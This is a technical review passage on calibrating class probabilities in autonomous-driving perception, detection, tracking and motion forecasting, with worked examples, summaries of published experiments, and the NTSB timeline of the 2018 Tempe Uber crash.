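The definition is weak if the set contains only one table. The no-regret guarantee then compares the planner's rule only with itself, and the other guarantee covers only an overall average, where errors can cancel out. The car in the earlier example, which braked hard for animals because its classifier mistook them for people, would meet the definition since its predicted loss was correct.

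*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test. For each action, an engineer collects the inputs for which the table selects that action and compares their average vector with the frequencies of the true classes. The car that braked hard for animals fails this test, because its vectors predict people among the inputs where it brakes, but only animals appear. The six-vector classifier also fails, because the planner keeps its speed only in group A, where the vector gives people a probability of 10% and their true frequency is 20%.

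If hitting an animal carries no loss, the same classifier passes the test. The planner then keeps its speed in groups A and B, where the average vector and the true frequencies are both (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and the two averages also match for the four groups where it brakes. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when a classifier passes this test, acting on its vectors as if they were true is the best policy in the worst case, meaning under whichever true frequencies allowed by the test give the highest loss. Another policy may do better under the actual frequencies. Here, keeping speed only in group B would reduce the loss from 13.33 to 12.5, but someone who knows only that the classifier passed can't tell that the people are all in group A.

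The same worst-case reasoning shows that the usual tests are of little use with the original table, where the loss for an animal is 10. Suppose an engineer knows the six vectors and that they pass the top-class and class-wise tests, but doesn't know the true frequencies. In groups A to F these could be (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the vectors would still pass both tests. The expected loss from keeping speed would then be 15, 16, 20, 46, 52 and 71, which is never less than the loss from braking. A planner that guarded against the worst case would always brake, as it would without a classifier. Caution doesn't always reduce performance this much. When Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on bicycle-hire data, under a different partial guarantee, its average payoff was 0.463, against 0.474 for a rule that trusted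 the forecasts. Under the conditions least favourable to the trusting rule, the cautious rule averaged 0.412 against 0.393.

A car makes more than one decision from the same vectors. Kiyani and colleagues show that one classifier can serve several known tables if it passes the test for every action in each table.

Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) warn in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* that comparing costs alone can hide errors when the classes form a hierarchy. In driving, the first question might be whether any creature is ahead, and the second whether it is a person or an animal. Suppose the predicted vector is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and the true frequencies are (0.13, 0, 0.87). The classifier overestimates how often there is a creature (40% against 13%) and underestimates how many of the creatures are people (a quarter against all of them). With the costs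 above, the first error raises the predicted cost of keeping speed by about 8.8 and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the predicted and actual costs are both 13. If the cost of hitting a person doubled, the predicted cost would be 23 and the actual cost 26. Futami and colleagues propose measuring each branching's contribution to the cost separately. Comparing average vectors would also reveal the error, but not how much each branching contributes.

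### When the top class is enough

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz et al., 2024) argues that for many applications, notions of calibration that go beyond the top class are "both difficult and useless". Its examples are selective classification, which rejects uncertain predictions; out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data; and active learning, which picks the examples that people should label next. All three can work with a single confidence score.

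Their method reduces calibration to one question, whether the prediction is correct. This makes much better use of the data. If developers set aside 25,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, only about 25 show any given class. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the single question has 20,000 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones. Calibrating each class separately can also change which class has the highest probability, and so lower the accuracy, whereas adjusting only the top probability does not change the prediction.

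The results of Le Coz and colleagues support their approach on their own measure. For one family of image classifiers, the average ECE on ImageNet was 4.4% before any correction. Histogram binning replaces a probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions. It raised the ECE to 6.6% when applied class by class, and lowered it to 0.5% when applied to the top class alone. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is unlikely to improve class-wise calibration, and that it helps less with ten classes or fewer. Driving systems often have about ten classes, so the argument from scarce data is weaker there, at least for the common classes.

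Top-class calibration is enough for some functions around a self-driving car. A developer choosing which recorded images to send for labelling can use the top probability, because a label costs about the same whatever the image shows. The same probability can help to flag unfamiliar objects for later review. Reading speed-limit signs is only a partial fit. The car can fall back on its map when the classifier is unsure, but mistaking a 30 for an 80 is more dangerous than the reverse, so the assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful holds only roughly.

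Class-wise calibration suits decisions about one class against all others, such as whether a vehicle ahead is an ambulance that the car must give way to. It is sufficient only if a false alarm is equally bad whatever the vehicle really is.

Speed and braking decisions fit neither description. A planner can't abstain in Zhao and colleagues' sense, because a moving car has to keep its speed, slow down or stop even when the classifier is uncertain, and the cost of each action depends on what is ahead. In the six-vector example, braking works like abstention, with a fixed cost of 15, but keeping speed doesn't work like naming a class, because being wrong about a person costs ten times as much as being wrong about an animal. For these decisions, developers need to test the classifier with the planner's own cost tables, or calibrate the full vector if they can't list those tables in advance.

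## Rare and dangerous classes in detection and segmentation

Segmentation networks and detectors compute a probability for every class, but the software that handles their output usually reduces each set of probabilities to a single label or deletes it before the planner can use it. A low probability of a person is easily lost this way, even if it was accurate.

### Two rules for labelling a pixel

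Segmentation software normally gives each pixel the class with the highest probability given the image, p(class | image). Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, call this the Bayes rule. They compare it with the maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the class that makes the observed image most probable, p(image | class). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

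p(image | class) = p(class | image) · p(image) / p(class)

Since p(image) is the same for every class, the maximum-likelihood rule amounts to dividing each class's probability by its frequency and choosing the class with the highest result.

In the paper's training data, people cover about 0.22% of the pixels and drivable road about 25%. Suppose the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.97 for road and 0.03 for person. The Bayes rule labels it road. The maximum-likelihood rule divides each probability by the class's share of the pixels, which gives 0.97/0.25 = 3.9 for road and 0.03/0.0022 = 13.6 for person, so it labels the pixel person. With only these two classes, the maximum-likelihood rule chooses person once the probability of a person exceeds 0.87%. This threshold lies between the probabilities at which the planner in the earlier example slows down and brakes hard.

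Such a low threshold works only if the low probabilities are accurate. If an overconfident network doubled this pixel's logits, the probability of a person would fall to about 0.001, and the maximum-likelihood rule would label the pixel road as well.

The maximum-likelihood rule also implies a cost table. In their work on the ethics of cost tables, Chan and colleagues show that the rule minimises expected cost if the cost of missing a class is inversely proportional to its frequency. In the example, missing a person would cost about 114 times as much as missing road. This ratio depends only on how rare people are, and rare classes are not necessarily vulnerable. In Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes from German cities, walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians, so the rule would give them similar protection. In *MetaFusion*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019)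 therefore merged the dataset's 19 classes into eight broad categories before counting frequencies.

Class frequencies also vary within an image. For example, people hardly ever appear near the top. The first paper measured each class's frequency separately at each pixel position. This helped in one constructed test, where a person stood in an unusual part of a cropped image. The rule labelled the person as a sign when it used a single frequency per class for the whole image, but labelled nearly all of the person correctly when it used local frequencies. However, dividing by a very small local frequency can make the rule choose a class with a negligible probability. In the upper part of many images, the rule labelled scattered pixels as "non-drivable" ground, a class that includes pavements and traffic islands.

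### More people found, more false alarms

For their main experiment, Chan and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 19,800 frames from a Volkswagen dataset and tested it on another 200. The dataset includes motorways and country roads, where people are rarer than in cities. The researchers evaluated the network by segment, a connected patch of pixels with the same label. They counted a real person segment as found if any predicted person segment overlapped it, even slightly.

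The Bayes rule missed 36% of the person segments and the maximum-likelihood rule missed 17%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 61%, which does not match these figures. The test images contained 368 person segments, while the Bayes rule predicted 289 and the maximum-likelihood rule predicted 857. On average, 61% of the pixels in a predicted person segment were correct under the Bayes rule and 37% under the maximum-likelihood rule.

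*MetaFusion* directly reports missed and false segments for pedestrians and riders, counted together, on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. It tests one network design with two image encoders, MobileNetV2 and the stronger Xception65.

| Rule | Missed, MobileNetV2 | False, MobileNetV2 | Missed, Xception65 | False, Xception65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 839 | 865 | 679 | 774 |
| Partial correction | 631 | 1,644 | 530 | 1,314 |
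| Maximum likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 421 | 3,003 |
| Maximum likelihood with filter | 553 | 1,606 | 508 | 1,272 |

The partial correction divides by 0.1 + 0.9 × frequency, so it can multiply a probability by at most ten. With MobileNetV2, it adds 3.7 false segments for each person segment it recovers, compared with 11 for the full correction. The ratio is worst in the last part of the correction, where moving from 99.5% to the full correction adds 1,730 false segments and recovers only nine real ones.

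The filter in the bottom row is a second classifier. For each person segment that appears only under the maximum-likelihood rule, it uses 56 features, such as position, uncertainty and neighbouring classes, to predict whether the segment overlaps a real person. If it predicts no overlap, the software goes back to the Bayes labels. The most informative feature by far was a bicycle next to the segment, which probably helps more with cyclists than with people on foot. The filter helped less with Xception65. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the network's more confident probabilities, which left fewer segments where the two rules disagreed and so less training data.

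Hand-chosen costs lead to the same trade-off. With the "altruistic" table described earlier, the network found almost every person pixel in the road area, but only 41.1% of the pixels it labelled as people there were correct, compared with 89.9% with equal costs. All of these results are from 2019, and newer networks would give different numbers. The trade-off will remain as long as networks are uncertain, because giving one class more weight can only change other labels to that class, and some of those changes will be wrong.

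### How a detector discards a 5% pedestrian

A detector has to decide whether a box contains an object, as well as what the object is. Many detectors use an extra class, called "background", for boxes that contain no object. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* describes this process in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that starts with 1,000 candidate boxes per image.

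Suppose one of these boxes surrounds a half-hidden pedestrian, and the detector gives it probabilities of 0.93 for background, 0.05 for person and 0.02 for cyclist. If these probabilities are right, the 5% chance of a person is just enough to make the planner in the earlier example brake hard. But software that keeps only the top class treats the box as empty, so the planner never receives it.

Other software ignores the background entry and deletes every box whose highest probability for an actual object is below a score threshold. A threshold of 0.3 deletes the pedestrian's box. High thresholds affect rare classes most. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested detectors at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and went no higher, to avoid losing the predictions for rare classes.

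The next step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, since Faster R-CNN often draws several boxes around the same object. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap alone can't distinguish a duplicate from a second object close to the first. If an adult with a score of 0.95 is standing in front of a child with a score of 0.05, and their boxes overlap enough, the child's box is deleted. Some software runs the procedure separately for each class, so a car's box can't delete a person's box, but one person's box can still delete another's. Finally, Faster R-CNN keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring boxes, so on a crowded street it may drop a low-scoring detection that it would have kept on an empty one.

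Sending every box to the planner could make it overestimate the risk by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose twenty boxes surround the same shadow, each with a 5% probability of a person. The chance that someone is there is still about 5%, but a planner that treated the boxes as independent would calculate 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Perception therefore has to merge duplicate boxes while preserving the low probability that a person is there.

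### Measured errors in detectors

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* also measured calibration before and after these filtering steps. For ten traffic-related classes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, filtering raised the class-wise error of Faster R-CNN from 0.030 to 0.085. The top-class error fell slightly, from 0.065 to 0.057, so a developer who measured only top-class error would have concluded that filtering helped. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, which let several boxes match the same object before filtering but only one box afterwards.

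On a simpler set with only giraffes and elephants, the probabilities before filtering were too low for the animals and too high for background. After filtering, the reverse was true. The two errors are linked because the class probabilities must sum to 1, and averaging the calibration curves of all the classes partly cancels them out.

DETR, a newer detector that learns to avoid duplicates instead of filtering them out, also gave the animals too much probability and background too little. By default, its training gives background examples a tenth of the normal weight. In the review, retraining DETR's last layers with 100 higher background weights generally improved its class-wise calibration, but the top-class error did not reflect the improvement.

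The review also tested the detectors on photographs that contained none of the classes they were trained to detect. The detectors predicted only background, with high probability, so their output for the flock of sheep in the earlier example would look the same as for an empty road.

These were ordinary photographs, but detectors trained on driving data have calibration errors too. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) tested a lidar detector on KITTI, a driving dataset, with "car" and "background" as the only classes. Its calibration error was 0.109. Scores above 0.7 were too low and scores below 0.7 were too high, so boxes with low scores contained cars even less often than the scores implied. The error in low scores would lead to unnecessary caution in traffic, but the experiment did not test calibration for pedestrians.

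Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two more recent detectors, one for cameras and one for lidar, on the ten classes of the nuScenes driving dataset. The calibration error, averaged over the classes, was 8.6% for the camera detector and 15.5% for the lidar detector. With simulated sensor faults and bad weather, it rose to 13.0% and 22.5%. On normal data, a single correction curve for all classes (isotonic regression) reduced the error only to 7.5% and 9.9%, while a separate curve for each class reduced it to 3.0% and 1.9%. The same score must therefore have corresponded to different probabilities of being correct for different classes. These figures all exclude boxes with scores below 0.05, the lowest threshold in the experiment.

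### Space without boxes

Even a perfectly calibrated list of boxes does not give the probability that someone is standing where there is no box. Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, argue that perception systems should report that probability separately for each relevant area, such as the lane ahead. In fog, for example, the planner could then slow down because an undetected pedestrian had become more likely, even though the detected objects were the same.

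Kängsepp and Kull tested the idea with FIERY, a network that turns images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. Each cell of the map is half a metre wide and has a probability of being occupied. They trained the network on pedestrians from the nuScenes dataset. For an area of 10 by 20 metres in front of the car, they removed the cells of detected pedestrians, added up the remaining probabilities and divided by five, the number of cells a typical pedestrian covers.

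The resulting probability of an undetected pedestrian was mostly too low, with a calibration error of 0.011. Recalibrating each cell made the probabilities for the cells more accurate, but it raised the error for the area to 0.069 and made the area's probabilities mostly too high. Recalibrating the probability for the area directly reduced the error to 0.003. Only about 30 undetected pedestrians appeared in the 4,096 test frames, so the exact values are uncertain. But the experiment shows that calibrating the probability for each cell does not guarantee a calibrated probability for the area, because neighbouring cells tend to be wrong together.

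Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, found the same problem in camera images. They placed 50 random rectangles on each Cityscapes test image and compared the predicted probability that each rectangle was free with what was there. For segmentation networks, they multiplied the road probabilities of all the pixels in the rectangle, which is correct only if the pixels are independent. If each of 1,000 pixels has a road probability of 0.999, the product is 0.37. For rectangles of that size, the calibration error was 0.22 with DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, and 0.06 with the newer SegFormer. A similar calculation from the box scores of the detectors Faster R-CNN and CenterNet gave an error of 0.99, almost the maximum. Box scores were not designed for this, but ordinary detectors provide no better estimate of whether a space is empty.

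The alternative that Riedlinger and colleagues propose is a network that predicts the density of object centres across the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of centres in it, m. If the centres follow a Poisson process, the standard model for points scattered at random, then

P(no object centre in the region) = exp(−m)

With m = 0.05, for example, the probability that the region is free is 95.1%. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, this model had a calibration error of 0.002 to 0.003, depending on the underlying network.

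The comparison is not quite fair, because the segmentation networks had to predict that a rectangle contained nothing but road, while the new model only had to predict that it contained no object centre. A pedestrian whose centre is just outside the rectangle may still have a leg in it. Riedlinger and colleagues also built a version that predicts the size of each object and estimates whether any object's box overlaps the rectangle, which is closer to what a car needs. This version had larger errors, at 0.07 to 0.11, and was less accurate as an ordinary detector than Faster R-CNN. The calibration tests covered only whether a region was free, not what might be in it.

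Occupancy networks cover empty space more directly. They divide the surroundings into small cubes and predict what, if anything, fills each one. According to *ReliOcc* (2024), methods for making these predictions reliable have been little studied. The paper adapts two existing approaches: training an uncertainty predictor together with the network, and fitting a scaling factor to a trained network. If errors in neighbouring cubes are linked as they are in FIERY's map, calibrating each cube's prediction will not be enough to calibrate the probability that a whole stretch of road is free.

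### What an average hides

A small calibration error can be misleading if most of the cases in the average are easy. In the Volkswagen data, a network that assigned zero probability to people at every pixel would have a class-wise error of only 0.0022 for people, because they cover 0.22% of the pixels. This error would hardly be noticeable when averaged with those of the other eleven classes.

Probabilities near zero have the same effect. FIERY's error per cell was 0.00035 even before recalibration, since most of the 186 million test cells were far from any pedestrian. In the test of the area ahead, at most 30 of the 4,096 frames contained an undetected pedestrian. Forecasting zero for every frame would therefore have given an error of about 0.007, lower than the network's 0.011, but would never have warned of a pedestrian.

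Even smaller errors can change a car's behaviour. If the classifier gives a person a probability of 0.5% instead of the correct 5% in one of every thousand cases, this adds only 0.000045 to the average error for the person class. But in the earlier example, that underestimate makes the car slow down when it should brake hard.

Beemelmanns and colleagues give every class equal weight, which helps, but an average error of 1.9% over ten classes could still mean that nine have no error and the tenth is off by 19 percentage points. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) lists two other measures, one that gives every bin equal weight and one that reports only the worst bin. But with ten bins of equal width, probabilities of 0.5% and 5% are still in the same bin.

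*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* includes objects that the detector misses completely by treating each one as a prediction of background with probability 1. An engineer who wants to check predictions that give a 5% probability of a pedestrian would need to do the same, look at the person class alone, and use much narrower bins near zero, which takes a lot of data.

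## Class probabilities in tracking and motion forecasting, and the 2018 Tempe crash

A planner needs a forecast of where an object will be in a few seconds as well as its current position. The forecast depends heavily on the object's class. A person standing at the kerb may step into the road, while a signpost will stay where it is. An error in the class probabilities can therefore distort both the estimate of how bad a collision would be and the forecast of where the object is going.

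### One forecast for each class

If a forecaster has a separate model of how each class moves, the probability of any future path is a weighted sum, which statisticians call a mixture:

p(path) = Σ_k p(class k) · p(path | class k)

Suppose an object beside the lane has a 0.6 probability of being a cyclist and a 0.4 probability of being a pedestrian, and that 5% of cyclists and 30% of pedestrians in that position cross in front of the car within three seconds. The probability of a crossing is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 15%. A forecaster that receives only the top class, "cyclist", estimates 5% because it leaves out the paths a pedestrian might take.

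Keeping only the top class also makes forecasts unstable. If the probability of a pedestrian rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the top-class forecast of a crossing jumps from 5% to 30%, while the mixture's forecast rises only from 17.3% to 17.8%.

The mixture's accuracy depends on the class probabilities. If an overconfident classifier returns 0.9 and 0.1 for the same object, the mixture gives a 7.5% chance of a crossing, half the correct figure. Like an expected cost, this chance is a weighted sum of the class probabilities. Each possible path has its own weights, so a forecaster uses many such sums at once.

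A mixture is different from an average path. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out that forecasters with a single output path tend to average over behaviours, such as turning right and going straight on. Averaging a cyclist's path along the lane with a pedestrian's path across it would likewise give a diagonal that neither is likely to take.

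The weights also have to account for how the object has been moving. Suppose a single-image classifier with full-vector calibration returns 0.6 for cyclist and 0.4 for pedestrian. These probabilities are correct on average over all objects that receive this vector. But the forecaster also has the object's speed, and nearly all the objects with this vector that are moving at 6 metres per second will be cyclists, so a pedestrian probability of 0.4 is far too high for them.

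*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that most forecasters use only an object's most probable class. It shows a scene in which an existing forecaster makes a sensible prediction for a correctly labelled car. When the same car is labelled "pedestrian", the predicted positions spread out so much that the self-driving vehicle's planned path suddenly changes. A wrong label can therefore cause a needless swerve as well as a missed danger. Wang and colleagues add that forecasting benchmarks usually assume perfect input from perception, and that researchers have rarely checked whether forecast probabilities are calibrated.

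### How overconfidence compounds over frames

A tracker receives many detections of the same object, so it can combine the evidence from successive frames. Bayes' rule gives the method. For the question of whether an object is a vehicle, it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this frame if vehicle) / (probability of this frame if not)

Suppose the evidence in each frame favours "vehicle" by 1.5 to 1, the frames are independent and the tracker starts from even odds. After five frames the odds are 1.5^5, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If an overconfident classifier reports each frame's evidence as 3 to 1, the tracker's odds become 3^5, or 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

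For a single frame, the classifier gives a 75% probability that the object is a vehicle when the correct figure is 60%, a gap of 15 percentage points. After the tracker combines five frames, the gap is only 11 points, so the usual measure of calibration error would be smaller. But the probability that the object is not a vehicle is now 0.4% instead of 12%, or 28 times too low, so the tracker's output gives little warning if the object is a pedestrian.

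Calibrating a classifier on single frames is not enough to calibrate the class probability of a track, because real frames are not independent. Two lidar scans a tenth of a second apart show an object from almost the same angle, with the same parts hidden. If a classifier assigns a class 60% probability in each of five identical frames, the correct probability stays at 60%, because the repeated frames add no evidence. A tracker that treated them as independent would report 88%, even if the classifier's output for each frame was perfectly calibrated.

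Researchers have tried several remedies. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) describes a lidar tracker that distinguishes cars, pedestrians, cyclists and background. It updates an object's class using only selected frames, treated as independent, because using two similar neighbouring frames would make the result overconfident. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) instead uses every classifier's output and accounts for the correlation between classifiers.

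Discarding all the history would waste useful evidence. In *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (2023), a network classifies a series of camera-trap images of a passing lynx and mistakes it for a wolf in the last one. The combined result is still "lynx", even though the method accounts for the correlation from using the same network on every image.

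A tracker can also go wrong by using the classifier's output directly as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, because that output already reflects how common each class was in training. Suppose 95% of the training examples were vehicles and 5% were pedestrians. Given a frame so blurred that it contains no information, a calibrated classifier returns 0.95 and 0.05. A tracker that multiplied these numbers over five such frames would reach odds of about 2.5 million to 1 for "vehicle" from no evidence. To avoid this, the tracker has to divide each frame's probabilities by the class frequencies, as the maximum-likelihood rule does for pixels, and count those frequencies only once, at the start of the track.

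### A filter tested on lane changes

In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering approach*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) use a recursive Bayesian filter to estimate the probabilities that a driver intends to keep the lane, change left or change right within the next few seconds. The data come from drone recordings of motorway traffic at 25 frames per second. At each frame, the filter starts from its previous probabilities, allows for the chance that the driver's intention has changed, and multiplies the result by the new evidence. In one version, the evidence comes from a classifier made of decision trees, whose outputs the researchers divide by the class frequencies in its training data.

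The filter's predicted class changed about a third less often than that of a similar classifier that received several frames at once, and its accuracy was comparable. Extending the filter's memory from nothing to the whole recording reduced these changes further and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Memory helped most when sensor data disappeared. In a test with simulated blackouts, a longer memory raised the accuracy of another version of the filter from about 65% to 85%.

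Steadier predictions still needed recalibration. Kılınç and colleagues recalibrated the filter's output after it had combined the frames, and left the classifier's probabilities for each frame unchanged. For the tree-based version, isotonic regression reduced the error in the probability of any lane change from 0.056 to 0.022, and the class-wise error from 0.037 to 0.021. Accuracy rose slightly, from 94.4% to 95.0%. Before the correction, this filter's average error was small, but its error was large when it gave a lane change a probability between 20% and 40%, a range where a planner might start to leave more room. Drivers changed lanes considerably more often than those probabilities implied.

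Correcting the filter's output can compensate for both overconfident and correlated frames, at least on average. But every track that reaches, for example, 99.6% gets the same corrected value, whether the evidence was one clear view or five poor ones that the filter treated as independent. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that their filter's independence assumptions hold only approximately.

The results may not apply to object types. A driver's intention can change at any time, and a filter that allows for this gives old evidence less weight over time. A car never turns into a pedestrian, so errors in a filter for object types could build up almost without limit. An engineer can prevent this by including a small chance of change anyway. If that chance is 1% per frame in a two-class filter, the filter never carries a probability above 99% into the next frame.

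A tracked object's class can change because a cyclist gets off and walks, or because the tracker attaches a new detection to the wrong object. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) estimates the uncertainty in an object's position and in which detection belongs to it. The forecaster then receives a spread around each past position instead of a single point. This accounts for errors in the path, but the forecaster would still need the class probabilities separately.

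### Labels that switch

Ivanovic and colleagues examined how often labels change in the Lyft Level 5 dataset, then the only public driving dataset with class probabilities. It contains 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto. The most probable class changed at least once for 2.1% of the objects. Most of these switches were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 objects switched between two named classes. In one scene, the software briefly labelled a car in the middle of a junction, about 20 metres away, as a pedestrian. In another, it labelled a pedestrian waiting to cross, less than 10 metres away, as a car.

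Ivanovic and colleagues tried to remove the switches by taking a majority vote over five frames, or half a second. This corrected only 1% to 3% of them, so most of the wrong labels must have lasted more than a moment.

The Lyft probabilities were nearly always one-hot, meaning close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the rest. Ivanovic and colleagues call them overconfident. They must be right about any object that went from "almost certainly a pedestrian" to "almost certainly a car", since at least one of those predictions was badly wrong. Near-certainty may have been justified for the 98% of objects whose label never changed, but we can't tell from the number of switches. In both cases, the probabilities are of little use to a forecaster because they contain hardly more information than the label.

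### Giving the forecaster the whole vector

To study less certain class probabilities, Ivanovic and colleagues released the PUP (Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction) dataset. It contains 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo and has eleven classes. A working camera and lidar system produced the probabilities frame by frame, without smoothing.

Their forecaster, HAICU, uses a single neural network instead of calculating the mixture explicitly. At each time step, the network receives the object's vector of class probabilities along with its position, speed and acceleration, and it learns to predict the object's motion over the next few seconds. The predictions clearly depend on the class. When the researchers labeled every object in a scene a pedestrian with certainty, HAICU predicted that the cars would move at walking pace, and when they gave every class the same probability, its forecasts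 spread out.

The paper compares HAICU with three relevant alternatives. Trajectron++, the forecaster that HAICU builds on, has separate components for different classes and uses only a class label. The mixture version produces separate outputs for each class and weights them by the class probabilities, as in the formula above. The one-hot version is HAICU with the top class set to 1 and the others to 0. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

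| Class (share of PUP) | Trajectron++ | Mixture | One-hot | HAICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (81.9%) | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Large vehicle (12.4%) | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Pedestrian (4.4%) | 0.97 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Bicycle (0.8%) | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Motorcycle (0.3%) | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Published overall figure | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.35 |

HAICU has the lowest overall error, and Ivanovic and colleagues conclude that the full vector of class probabilities improves forecasts. The results for individual classes support this less well. Compared with one-hot labels, the full vector reduced error for bicycles, made almost no difference for cars and slightly increased error for the other three classes. Trajectron++ had the lowest error for pedestrians, but it had the advantage of using each object's most frequent label over its whole track, which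 a car on the road could not know in advance.

The overall figures include a sixth class, "unknown", and match an average that weights all six classes equally. Over the five named classes alone, the average error is 1.18 metres with one-hot labels and 1.21 with the full vector. HAICU's overall advantage must therefore come from "unknown" objects, for which the published averages imply errors of about 2.6 metres with one-hot labels and 2.1 with the full vector. These objects make up only 0.1% of the dataset, about 200 in all, and only 15% of the scenes were for testing. Their vectors were also nearly one-hot already, so it is hard to see why the full vector would help with them in particular. The paper's likelihood scores, which cover the whole range of predicted paths, follow the same pattern.

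These results are weak evidence that the vector improves the typical forecast, but they don't rule out a benefit in dangerous cases. The distances in the table concern only the most likely path, so a forecaster could usefully keep a 10% chance that a pedestrian will cross without improving this measure. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) examines how class uncertainty affects a planner.

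The calibration of PUP's probabilities is also doubtful. Ivanovic and colleagues use entropy to measure how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.4 when eleven classes share it equally. The average is 1.10 for cars, the same as an even split over three classes, and 1.44 for pedestrians. Yet on a separate hand-labelled set from the same region, the classifier's top class was correct 96.8% of the time. If its top-class probabilities were calibrated at that accuracy, the average entropy could be no higher than about 0.22. Unless the PUP scenes were much harder than the hand-labelled ones, the classifier was strongly underconfident.

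A learned forecaster can partly correct for miscalibrated class probabilities. If objects with a car probability of 0.6 nearly always move like cars in the training data, the network can learn to treat 0.6 as near-certainty. That correction may fail after the classifier is updated, or in weather that changes the classifier's errors. An explicit mixture uses the probabilities as weights without adjusting them, so underconfident weights may be one reason the mixture version did badly on PUP. Ivanovic and colleagues offer another explanation, that the separate outputs all learned to fit the same paths and so lost some of their variety.

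### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, supervised by an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and predicted her path.

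| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
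| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The forecaster predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time an object's label changed, the forecaster stopped using the object's earlier positions. The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds as she crossed the road, but the forecaster repeatedly treated her as a new object.

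At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. Uber had designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. After that second, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking only to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

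The earlier delay mattered more than the one-second suppression. The car was about 107 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her. Moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 65 metres. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, compared with about 18 mph without the limit on build-up.

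### Whether class probabilities would have helped

Basing forecasts on a changing label clearly contributed to harm in this crash. The NTSB's timeline contains labels but no class probabilities, so the crash does not show that the classifier was miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can switch labels often. If the evidence is ambiguous and two classes both have a probability near 0.4, a tiny change in the image can change which one is more probable.

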